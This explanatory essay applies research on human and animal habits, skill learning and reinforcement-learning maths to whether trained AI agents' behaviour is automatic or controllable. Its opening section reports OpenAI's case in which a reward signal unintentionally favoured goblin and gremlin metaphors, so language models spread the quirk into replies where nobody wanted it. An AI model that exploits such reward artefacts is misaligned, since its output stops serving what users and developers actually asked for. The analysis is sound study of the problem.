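# How learned behaviour becomes automatic in artificial agents, and when control over it is lost

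## What does it mean to call an artificial agent's behaviour automatic?

In psychology, automatic behaviour is behaviour that runs with little attention or deliberate choice, usually after long practice, such as walking, reading or typing. People now also apply the word to artificial agents, meaning computer programs that select actions such as moves in a game, calls to other software or replies in a conversation. Many of these programs learn by reward. An action that earns reward becomes more frequent, and with enough reward it can start to appear whenever a familiar cue does, whether or not it suits the occasion. People may then call the action a reflex and ask whether the agent can still control it. The word "reflex" covers several different conditions, and an agent can be in one of them without being in the others.

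OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's language models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. After that model's launch, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the creatures to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It had trained its models to write in that playful style by rewarding replies that fitted it, but the scoring also favoured creatures, which nobody at the company had intended. In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, replies that mentioned a goblin or gremlin tended to score higher than replies to the same problem that did not.

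The goblin mentions spread beyond Nerdy replies, so the problem was more than careless scoring. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a third of the mentions came from other replies. Some of those were no doubt appropriate, as in stories about goblins, so the training records are better evidence of the spread. As mentions rose in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without them, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. If the rate doubled in one set, it roughly doubled in the other, though the two rates could still be far apart.

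An assistant that was rewarded for a certain kind of reply began to give it even when nobody had asked for it. It is hard to say whether this behaviour is a reflex, since that depends on where in the system the tendency is located.

### How a language model picks up a behaviour

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and don't change while people use the model. The context is the text the model is currently given: the user's message, the conversation so far, and any instructions the developer has placed before it.

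The training program first runs the model on passages from an enormous collection of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the weights so that this token would have been more probable. This yields a model that can continue almost any document but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then usually train it in the same way on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, and a scorer (a person, a program or another model) gives each reply a number, called the reward. The training program then changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This change, called reinforcement, makes a rewarded action more likely in similar situations.

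Reinforcement acts on the agent's policy: the rule, stored in the learning system, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model the situation is the context x, and the action can be a whole reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. Its probability is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

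This explains much of the goblin habit. The reward is for the reply as a whole, and in the simplest training methods, an update that makes the reply more probable pushes up on every factor in the product, including the one for "goblin". Incidental words in good replies are therefore reinforced along with whatever made the replies good. Nothing in the formula confines the change to contexts that contain the Nerdy instructions, because the same weights serve every context. OpenAI also reports that some of the model's own replies, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later fine-tuning data, which made the problem worse by reinforcing the habit in the next round of training.

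OpenAI's repair also shows the difference between weights and context. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Those measures shape the weights of later models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the context, in the developer prompt of its coding tool Codex. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the creatures back.

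Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text the model produces for its own use before it answers or acts. Each token joins the context and can affect everything after it, so a model can set out two options and compare them before it replies. This is the nearest thing a language model has to visible deliberation, but it is an imperfect sign of deliberation, because a model may compute intermediate steps internally without writing any reasoning, or write a page of reasoning when its answer is already fixed.

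Researchers look beyond the text by examining the model's internal activity. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact or a decision from h. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether h at the start of a reply predicts a creature metaphor later on. She records h at the start of many replies, labels each by whether a creature later appeared, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the creature replies and low for the rest. If the score also works on new replies, the information was present at that point. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to occur with creature metaphors, such as a playful topic.

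Steering complements probing. The researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model is running, where v is a chosen vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activity on two kinds of text. If adding v makes goblins appear in the reply and subtracting it removes them, then activity in that direction can change the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show. A large enough α will distort many other things too, so the researcher has to check that the rest of the reply is still intact.

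### Four properties under one word

When people call a trained behaviour reflexive, they may mean any of the following.

- No deliberation: the agent acts without first comparing options or working through steps.
- Insensitivity to changed outcomes: the action continues after its result has stopped being worth anything. Psychologists check for this by making the outcome worthless, a test called outcome devaluation.
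- Resistance to override: the action continues, or is hard to stop, when an instruction or a competing goal calls for something else.
- No access for report: the agent cannot state correctly what it did or what led to it.

The goblins show how easily one of these can be mistaken for another. They appeared where the Nerdy reward did not apply because the behaviour had spread to new situations, but this looks like insensitivity to outcomes. A test of outcomes would have to start where goblins had been rewarded, make that reward worthless, and check whether the goblins persist before further training can reduce them. GPT-5.5 does not provide that test either. Its goblins increased although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found many creature words in its fine-tuning data, so it was still being trained to produce them.

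The other properties are no better settled. OpenAI tried to override the behaviour with a stopgap instruction, but gives no figure for how well it worked. Its investigation relied on word counts and reward scores, which cannot show whether the model deliberated before mentioning a goblin or could have explained why it did. The technical claim that the model has a "goblin reflex" would need evidence that nobody has published.

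### The typist who can stop

Human typing shows how little these properties depend on each other. *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* summarises an account by the psychologists Logan and Crump in which an outer loop produces the words and an inner loop turns each word into keystrokes. Skilled typists do not deliberate over the keystrokes. They also have poor access to them, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), which reports that skilled typists could not identify the positions of many keys on a standard keyboard. Kristy Snyder, the study's first author, concluded that people can do "extremely complicated things without knowing explicitly what we are doing". Her typists located keys correctly 57% of the time on a blank keyboard, compared with 94% accuracy in normal typing.

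A process like that can still be stopped after it has started. Gordon Logan, who supervised Snyder's study, had tested this decades earlier by asking professional typists to type a word or a sentence until a signal told them to stop. According to *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, he concluded that they were equally likely to stop at any point in the word or sentence, and that their stopping time did not depend on whether the signal came before or after they had begun to type. Professional typists may have had a lot of practice at stopping, for example to answer the telephone. But people who spend three hours learning a new sequence of key presses show much the same pattern. The presses come to need less attention, and the time it takes to stop them does not measurably change.

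A skilled typist can type without deliberating, and largely without being able to report how they do it, yet still have no difficulty overriding the behaviour. Reading can be hard to override even when the reader can describe what is happening. A fluent reader shown the word "red" in blue ink is slow to name the ink colour, despite knowing exactly what causes the difficulty.

Even a couple of cases like these count as evidence. Moors (2016) points out in *Automaticity* that a researcher can show that one factor is not necessary for another with a single instance of the second without the first. Finding that an agent acts without deliberation therefore does not justify assuming that the action is hard to stop.

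### Bargh's features of automaticity

Psychologists define automatic processes by four features: awareness, intention, efficiency and controllability. The social psychologist John Bargh set these out in 1994, and Wegner and Bargh use them as a working definition in a later handbook chapter on control and automaticity. A person does not intend an automatic process and is not aware of it. The process is efficient, meaning that it runs before the person has had a chance to reflect, and it is difficult to control or inhibit even for a person who knows about it.

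Awareness and controllability apply fairly well to artificial agents, as whether the agent can report a process and whether the process can be overridden. Efficiency is close to "no deliberation" but not the same. In people, an efficient process is one that needs little attention, which experimenters test by adding a second task and looking for a slowdown. That test has no obvious equivalent for a typical language model, which uses roughly the same computation on every token, trivial or hard. The usual substitute is the amount of reasoning the model writes before it acts, a measure with the weaknesses already described.

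Intention is difficult to apply to a language model. Moors says a person controls a process when they have a goal about it, the desired state comes about, and the goal causes that state. An intended process is one caused by a goal to engage in it, while a process is controlled in the other sense if a goal to prevent, change or interrupt it can counteract it. Nothing in a language model corresponds neatly to a goal in this sense, though an instruction in the context or an aim written in the chain of thought is a candidate. Testing for insensitivity to changed outcomes can avoid this problem. If an action continues after its result has become worthless, a desire for that result is not driving it. This criterion comes from research on animal learning and is not on Bargh's list.

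A person can also intend to start a process without intending the course it takes. Wegner and Bargh note that in research on skills the typist or driver types or drives knowingly and on purpose, however automatic the details have become. They also retell William James's story of a husband whose wife sends him upstairs to dress for unexpected dinner guests. His mind is on his day at work, and when the guests arrive he is in his nightclothes, asleep in bed. He meant to go upstairs but not to go to bed. He could presumably have stopped himself, but he never tried, so the story is not evidence that his behaviour resisted override. Similarly, unwanted behaviour in a language model is not evidence of such resistance if nobody has yet told the model to drop it.

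Researchers dispute how closely the features of automaticity go together in people. Bargh himself, writing with Melnikoff, later criticised the idea that thinking divides into two types, each with its own matching set of features. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) replied that theories of two types of thinking never required the features to occur together and could rest on a single distinction. The dispute changes little for artificial agents, since neither side defends inferring one feature from another. Moors advises specifying which features one means whenever one calls a process automatic.

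### Access and felt experience

"Awareness" is ambiguous in another way, which matters more for machines than for typists. Moors reports that philosophers traditionally distinguish two ingredients of consciousness, its content (such as an apple someone sees) and what it is like to have that content (such as how the apple's redness looks to that person). Conscious access is close to content but is defined more practically, as the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.

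Experimenters can test access, but the test is easy to get wrong. On Moors's analysis, being conscious of a process means being conscious of its input, its output and the transition from one to the other. A language model has the user's message and its own earlier words in its context, so it can quote the input and the output. A model that correctly answers "yes, I mentioned a goblin" may only be drawing on the transcript, as any reader could. Access to the transition is harder to test, because a model's claim about it is weak evidence until someone compares it with the model's internal activity, for instance by steering the model and checking whether its report reflects the change.

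Experiments of this kind provide evidence about access, not felt experience. A system might report its internal states accurately and feel nothing, or fail to report them and still feel something. Much of the discussion of an agent "losing conscious control" does not depend on whether the agent feels anything. Researchers can study access, including whether information about an action is still available to the processes that could check or stop it, without knowing whether the system is conscious.

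## How do deliberate actions become habits and skills in animals and people?

A hungry rat that gets food pellets by pressing a lever may press it to get the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the pellets keep coming. Psychologists distinguish between them with outcome devaluation, which reduces the food's value to the rat without changing the lever.

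### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught the rats an aversion to one of the foods. Experimenters usually do this by injecting lithium chloride around the time the animal eats, so that it feels sick. The experimental group learned an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group learned an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

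The control group was needed because an aversion to any food might have made the rats press the lever more slowly. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

The absence of food during the test matters even more. If pressing had still produced pellets, a rat could have tasted one and learned on the spot to stop, and even a habit would fade in the same way. Because the test provided no food, no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet that disgusted it. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing the lever produced the pellet, and that the pellet was now bad.

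Goal-directed action therefore has two requirements, set out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). The agent must know that the action leads to the outcome, and it must be able to judge the outcome by its current needs and use that judgement to decide whether to act. If either requirement is not met, the agent continues the action after the outcome is devalued.

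### What longer training changes

Rats with much more practice often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The same rat can do this with one lever but not with another. Rats that have earned about 500 rewards from a lever in one box, and 50 rewards of a different food from a lever in a second box, press the second lever less after eating their fill of its food. Eating their fill of the first lever's food does not reduce how much they press the first lever.

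The usual explanation is that two kinds of control develop side by side. One depends on the link between the press and its outcome. The other is a direct association between the cue and the press, which each reward strengthens slightly, regardless of what the food is later worth. With enough repetition, this association dominates and the press becomes a habit.

Habit formation depends on how the experimenter hands out the food as well as on the number of repetitions. On a ratio schedule, a certain number of presses earns a reward, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed, and most extra presses earn nothing. Interval schedules produce habits more readily, possibly because the rat experiences only a loose connection between how much it presses and how much it gets. Long training could loosen the connection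 further, because a rat that presses steadily rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press.

*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol on a ratio schedule still pressed less when they had just had access to alcohol, even after at least 100 sessions. Long training was expected to make them insensitive to this kind of devaluation, but with further training some rats became less sensitive and others more so. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested different groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days on an interval schedule and found sensitivity to devaluation only after 8 days. Overtraining could explain the insensitivity at 16 days but not at 2, so insensitivity to devaluation does not by itself show that an action was once deliberate and has since become a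 habit.

### Goal-directed control can survive the habit

An overtrained rat may fail the test because long practice has destroyed its knowledge of what the lever produces, or because that knowledge survives but no longer controls its pressing. Experimenters cannot tell which from behaviour alone, so they have intervened in the brain.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and then trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules. After the experimenters paired the sucrose with illness, intact rats kept pressing, while the damaged rats pressed less. Both groups had cut their sucrose consumption similarly, so a stronger aversion in the damaged rats doesn't explain the difference. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial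 striatum did not have the same effect. Because the damage came before training, the experiment shows that a habit fails to take over without the dorsolateral striatum, but not whether a rat that already has the habit can regain goal-directed control.

Coutureau and Killcross (2003) overtrained rats to press a lever for food, temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small area at the front of the brain, and then gave the devaluation test. Rats with a working infralimbic cortex pressed regardless of what the food was worth, while rats with an inactivated one pressed less when the food had been devalued. The lever produced no food during the test, so these rats couldn't have relearned what it was for and must have kept that knowledge through overtraining. This is good evidence that overtraining can suppress goal-directed control without erasing it.

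In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) found something similar in mice with a more precise method. They used light to inhibit the infralimbic cortex only at the moment of each habitual press. The mice became sensitive again to a change in whether pressing produced the reward. This is a different test of goal-directed control from spoiling the food.

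The infralimbic cortex may have more to do with whether goal-directed or habitual control applies in a given situation than with habits as such. In the experiments of *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, rats learned a response that was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another, and inactivating this area turned the goal-directed action into a habit. Whatever the area's exact role, an action can shift from goal-directed to habitual and back.

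### How practice turns rules into skills

Research on skill starts instead from the observation that practised actions become fast and take little attention. In their 1967 book *Human Performance*, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided this change into three stages. In the cognitive stage, a learner works from instructions, often talking herself through them, and makes many mistakes. In the associative stage, she connects particular cues with particular movements and makes fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, she performs the action quickly and has attention free for other things. These stages describe a learner driver's progress quite well, but they don't explain how it happens.

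In 1982, the cognitive psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism for how deliberate actions become skills. He distinguished knowledge that a person can state from condition-action rules, which have the form "if this is the situation, do that". A beginner can state the knowledge but has only very general rules for using it. For example, to follow the instruction "when the engine races, press the clutch and move to a higher gear", a learner has to recall it, hold it in mind, notice that the engine is racing, work out that the instruction applies, and then carry out each part.

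Anderson called the next step proceduralisation. Each successful use of the instruction helps to build a specific rule with its content already inside:

*If the goal is to drive on and the engine is racing in second gear, press the clutch and move to third.*

With this rule, the driver can act without recalling an instruction. A related process merges rules that regularly follow one another, so that several steps become one. Both processes make the action faster and help explain why a skilled person can have trouble describing what she does, because she no longer uses the instructions and may forget them. The typists who could not place the keys on a blank keyboard are in a similar position.

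However, the compiled rule still has a goal in its condition, so it no longer applies if the driver decides to stop the car. A proceduralised skill is therefore automatic, in that it runs without deliberation, but it need not be a habit in the sense used in the rat experiments, because it can still depend on what the person wants.

Gordon Logan, whose work on typing showed that skilled movements remain easy to stop, proposed a different mechanism in 1988. In his theory, people remember individual cases and don't necessarily compile a rule. In one of his tasks, people check sums made of letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C. A beginner has to count through the alphabet, so adding a larger number takes longer. Each time she solves a sum, she stores a memory of it. When the sum comes up again, she starts counting and recalling at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.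 As she stores more memories of a sum, she becomes more likely to recall the answer before she finishes counting.

The theories differ on whether practice should help with new cases. A compiled rule should help with any that fit its condition, but memories of old cases should not. Practice on alphabet sums carries over poorly to sums with other letters, which favours Logan's account for that task. That account is less plausible as a full explanation of driving, where no two situations are quite the same.

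Both theories aim to explain a regularity known as the power law of practice. If N is the number of times a person has performed a task, the time she needs is roughly

time = a + b N^(−c)

Here a is the fastest time practice can reach, b is the most time it can save, and c sets how quickly the time falls. Suppose a is 0.4 seconds, b is 3.6 seconds and c is 0.5. The first attempt takes 4.0 seconds, the fourth 2.2, the hundredth 0.76 and the ten-thousandth about 0.44. The time falls by more than three seconds over the first hundred attempts and by about a third of a second over the next 9,900.

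Logan could derive this curve from his race. Suppose the chance that a single memory takes longer than time t to arrive is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the typical time and k the shape of the distribution. If N memories race independently, the chance that none has arrived by time t is

exp(−N(t/s)^k)

This is the formula for one memory with s replaced by s·N^(−1/k). The winning time therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), which is the power law with c = 1/k. If k is 2, quadrupling the number of memories halves the retrieval time. The derivation leaves out the calculation, which matters early in practice but rarely finishes before retrieval later.

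A good fit to the curve is fairly weak evidence for either theory, because averaging across people can produce something close to a power curve even when no individual follows one. This can happen, for example, if each person's time falls exponentially but at a different rate.

### Five attempts to create habits in people

Experiments have given mixed results on whether overtraining makes actions habitual in people, as it appears to do with lever pressing in rats. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people were less sensitive to devaluation after three days of pressing keys for snacks than after one day. De Wit and her co-authors tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by overtraining, twice by repeating Tricomi's procedure, and failed each time.

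| What people did | Shorter and longer training | How the outcome lost its value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | Responses fell by 74% for the disconnected side and 2% for the other, with no reliable effect of training |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece | Responses fell by 79% for the removed side and not at all for the other; more training did not steadily weaken the effect |
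| Pressed keys for pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins began to cost points | Almost no difference between cues |
| Pressed keys for snacks (New York) | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack | Both groups favoured the other snack equally |
| Pressed keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack | Both groups favoured the other snack equally |

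An experiment may fail to find an effect only because it was too small to detect it. For the coin and snack tasks, de Wit and colleagues calculated that the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to sensitivity as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made no difference. The results of the shock and noise tasks were much less decisive.

One result from Amsterdam suggests that the longer training had some effect. People who practised for three days agreed more strongly than those with less practice that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although both groups were equally sensitive to the value of the snacks. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one of four questionnaire items and the groups' overall scores did not reliably differ. Still, we would expect this result if practice made pressing require less thought but left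 it sensitive to its outcome.

People are much harder than rats to train into habits, possibly because they need more time. One diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days on average to form, with a range from 18 to 254. The tasks may also be so simple that people can easily reason about what to do. For example, a student who has just heard that a shock can no longer happen can tell herself not to press. Several of the tasks also gave people more than one response to choose from during training, and similar choices keep rats goal-directed even after long practice. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the five experiments do not show which.

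*The evaluation of devaluation* later replaced the snacks with money, partly because experimenters can't make people eat until they are truly tired of a food, and again found no effect of longer training. Other researchers had suggested that even brief training makes people as habitual as they will get. *The evaluation of devaluation* instead attributes the apparent habits to faulty devaluation, since pressing for a snack is goal-directed if the participant still wants it. In two experiments, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used a different test, weakening the link between response and reward, and found that people adjusted about equally well whether they had trained a little or a lot.

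### Habits that appear under time pressure

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had more success by limiting the time people had to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes their experiment, in which participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped after about 40 trials, when they had learned the pairings. Both groups then learned a revised version in which two pictures had swapped keys. When people had to respond very quickly, the heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

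This looks like a race, much like the one in Logan's theory. The old response is ready early, and the new one replaces it if there is time. The heavily trained people had evidently learned the new pairings, since they used them when they had time. A latent habit can therefore be present in someone whose unhurried behaviour looks entirely goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found the same pattern over a longer timescale. Overtraining biased people towards their old responses at about half a second to one second, and the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

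Swapping keys changes the rule without devaluing an outcome, so it tests whether a practised response is briefly hard to override, not whether a person would keep acting for something worthless. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared swapping and devaluation directly. Two groups had the same 1,440 training trials over six days, learning to contact imaginary organisations by phone or by bicycle. In the test, tones marked when to respond, and the organisation appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before that moment.

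In the group that had to swap responses, people with the least time to respond were right on 89% of trials where the rule was unchanged and 64% where it had changed. Old responses became much rarer as time increased. In the group that had to stop responding for a devalued outcome, people held back on about 83% of the relevant trials even with the least time. More time did not make the remaining presses rarer. If anything, they became slightly more common, largely because two participants acted against the instructions. After correcting for people's general reluctance to press, Rafei and colleagues found that extra time made behaviour somewhat less habitual, but the effect was much smaller than for swapped responses.

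Part of the difference may arise because doing nothing is the right answer on a devaluation test, and a hurried person who can't decide may do nothing. Forgetting is another problem, because someone who has forgotten what an action leads to will fail the test even without a habit. Between the first and last sessions, people's knowledge of which organisation led to which outcome fell from 93% to 79% correct, and those who knew less tended to discriminate less between valued and devalued outcomes. The experiment also lacked a lightly trained group, so it can't show how many of the early errors came from long practice and how many from haste.

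People also keep some control over a practised response under time pressure. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* gave people 600 milliseconds to respond and found that a model in which a habit grows with repetition predicted their choices better than one without a habit. According to the modelling, at least half the participants also adjusted the habit's influence depending on whether it helped or hindered their current goal.

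### Two explanations of compulsion

The difficulty of separating habits from weak control matters in psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat actions such as checking or washing, often while knowing that they make no sense. Claire Gillan, who co-authored the paper on the five failed experiments, had earlier used the shock-avoidance task with such patients. After three trials per cue, the patients did as well as healthy people on the devaluation test, but after another 30 per cue, they pressed more often than healthy people to avoid a shock that could no longer come.

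Patients may form habits faster or more strongly. Alternatively, everyone in the experiment may have learned the association between cue and press, with the patients less able to override it. If so, the groups looked alike after brief training because the association was still weak. The devaluation test cannot distinguish these explanations, because a person can fail it through an unusually strong habit or unusually weak goal-directed control.

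De Wit and her colleagues favour weak control, partly because of their own failures to strengthen habits with extra training. If extra training barely changes how healthy people perform on these tests, the tests probably don't measure habit strength very well, and a difference between patients and healthy people is more likely to come from something else. Other findings also support weak control. On the task with devalued pictures, patients' errors were related to how well they knew which outcome followed each response, but not to how well they knew which response went with each cue. A later brain-imaging study linked their errors on the avoidance task to unusual activity in the caudate, which earlier work had connected with goal-directed control. It found no difference in the putamen, which researchers associate with habits.

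These findings concern obsessive-compulsive disorder and may not apply to every condition in which people repeat unwanted actions. For Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence, there is preliminary evidence that brain areas involved in habits do contribute to patients' failures on devaluation tests.

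## What does repeated reward do to a learning system's choices?

We know a program's learning rule, so we can calculate what reward does, whereas psychologists can only infer what practice changes inside a rat or a person. Even under one of the simplest rules, the longer an action has been rewarded, the longer the program takes to stop choosing it, which looks like overtraining.

### Two actions and one number

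Suppose a program answers customers' questions, and each time it can either look the answer up in a database or answer directly. Its policy depends on one number, x, its preference for looking things up. The probability of a lookup is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When x is 0, the two actions are equally likely. After each choice the program receives a reward r and adjusts x. Under a standard rule called policy gradient, with the learning rate set to 1, a lookup adds r(1 − p) to x, and a direct answer subtracts rp. Lookups happen with probability p and direct answers with probability 1 − p, so if they earn r₁ and r₂, the average change in x is

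p · r₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) · r₂p = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The reward gap, r₁ − r₂, sets the direction of learning. The factor p(1 − p) slows learning as the program's choices become more predictable. It falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

Now let lookups earn 1 and direct answers nothing, and treat x as changing smoothly at this average rate. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^x + e^(−x), the time x takes to rise from 0 is

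t = 2x + e^x − e^(−x)

| Probability of a lookup | Preference x | Time to reach it from 0.5 | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 13 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 108 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1,013 | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose the database then goes out of date, so that direct answers earn 1 and lookups earn nothing. The gap in reward changes sign but the factor p(1 − p) stays the same, so x takes as long to fall as it took to rise. A program whose lookup probability had reached 0.99 returns to 0.5 after 108 units of time, while one that had reached 0.999 takes 1,013. The extra training raised the lookup probability by less than one percentage point but made the behaviour more than nine times slower to undo.

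The program has not shifted from goal-directed to habitual control, although this resembles the behaviour of an overtrained rat. It would fail an outcome devaluation test whether it had been trained for one trial or a thousand, because x contains no information about what the reward was. Longer training only makes it slower to learn from new rewards.

The calculation assumes fixed rewards, exact average updates and no exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for trying less likely actions. A real program learns from the choices it happens to make, which makes reversal even harder. After the database goes out of date, a lookup gets no reward and so leaves x unchanged. A program that chooses lookup with probability 0.999 takes 1,000 choices on average to give its first direct answer, and about one such program in twenty would still not have given one after 3,000. The first direct answer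 lowers x by about 1, and the next takes about 370 more choices. Returning to a probability of 0.5 takes about 1,600 choices on average. Common versions of the rule compare each reward with a running average, so an unrewarded lookup does lower x, but at 0.999 only by about a thousandth.

### Stored values and planning

Another kind of learner estimates what each action is worth and chooses by comparing the estimates. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the usual update. For a task that ends after one choice, it is

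Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action and η is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. Suppose η is 0.1 and the value of a lookup has settled at 1. If lookups stop being rewarded, the value falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and is below 0.5 after seven lookups, however long it had been at 1. The slow reversal in the first example therefore comes from the rule used there, not from learning from reward in general.

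When a reward is devalued, the stored value of an action doesn't change until the agent acts and experiences the result. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) based a theory of habit on this fact in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They proposed that the brain has two controllers. One uses stored values, and the other plans using what it has learned about the result of each action, for example that pressing a lever delivers food to a tray and that going to the tray gets the food. When the food loses its value, the planner's estimate for the lever falls immediately, but the lever's stored value stays high.

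Daw and his co-authors suggested that when the two controllers disagree, the less uncertain one sets the value of the action. Early in training this is the planner, because each experience improves its picture of the whole task, whereas stored values pass information back from the food only one step at a time. Later, both controllers' uncertainty levels off above zero, because both give less weight to old evidence in case the task has changed. Each step of the planner's calculation also adds some noise. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and in their simulations its stored value eventually becomes more certain than the planner's estimate, so the press becomes a habit. Going to the tray is only one step away, and the planner keeps control of it.

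The theory also gives a reason why rats, and perhaps people, stay goal-directed when they have a choice of responses. The same amount of experience is then spread over more situations, and having less data for each makes stored values especially unreliable.

On this account habits are rational, because both controllers pursue the same reward and each takes over where it is likely to be more accurate. But when control shifts depends on how much noise the planner adds at each step, which Daw and colleagues assumed and did not measure, and they aimed only to match the general pattern of the animal results. Iguchi's rats were insensitive to devaluation after two days of training and sensitive after eight. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which the planner should have been in control at two days.

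Some learners fall between the two. An agent can store how often it expects to reach each future state from the present one, and multiply these expectations by what each state is currently worth. Carvalho and colleagues call the stored part the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ from state s, with later visits counting for less, then

V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) · R(s′)

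If the food is spoiled, R changes and so does V. If someone blocks the route to the food, M is out of date and the agent has to relearn it. Such an agent would pass an outcome devaluation test without planning, so sensitivity to outcomes does not prove deliberation.

### Habit as pure repetition

In the rules so far, it is reward that strengthens an action. An older idea, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the law of exercise, is that doing something makes it more likely to happen again, whatever comes of it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned this into a model of habit in 2019, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses their equation. Each time the action occurs, its habit strength H closes a fixed fraction α of the distance to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 and a start at 0, the strength after n repetitions is

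H = 1 − (1 − α)^n

If α is 0.1, H is 0.65 after ten repetitions, 0.88 after 20 and 0.995 after 50. Reward does not appear in the equation and affects H only indirectly, because an agent tends to repeat actions that were rewarded.

*Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which habits also fade. At each time step, habit strength falls by a fraction d of its current value, and if the behaviour occurs in its usual setting, the strength also rises by a fraction g of its distance to 1. With daily repetition, habit strength levels off at g/(g + d), so a gain of 0.1 and a decay of 0.02 would give a ceiling of 0.83.

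They tested the equation on toothbrushing. In two studies, with 40 and 79 participants, they encouraged people to brush twice a day and tracked their brushing for about three weeks with motion sensors on their toothbrushes. Habit strength computed from the sensor records predicted later brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits did. But the equation had an advantage over those ratings because it used the record of past brushing. It predicted better than a simple count of past brushing, which is a stricter comparison, only in the larger study.

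Testing whether reward or repetition builds a habit requires varying them separately, which Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did with two new tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit was in the test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to measures based on value. The modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also favoured habits that grow through repetition alone. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a similar bias towards repeating choices and separates it from reward learning. Together, these papers are decent evidence that repetition contributes to human habits, but weaker evidence that reward adds nothing of its own, particularly outside short laboratory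 tasks.

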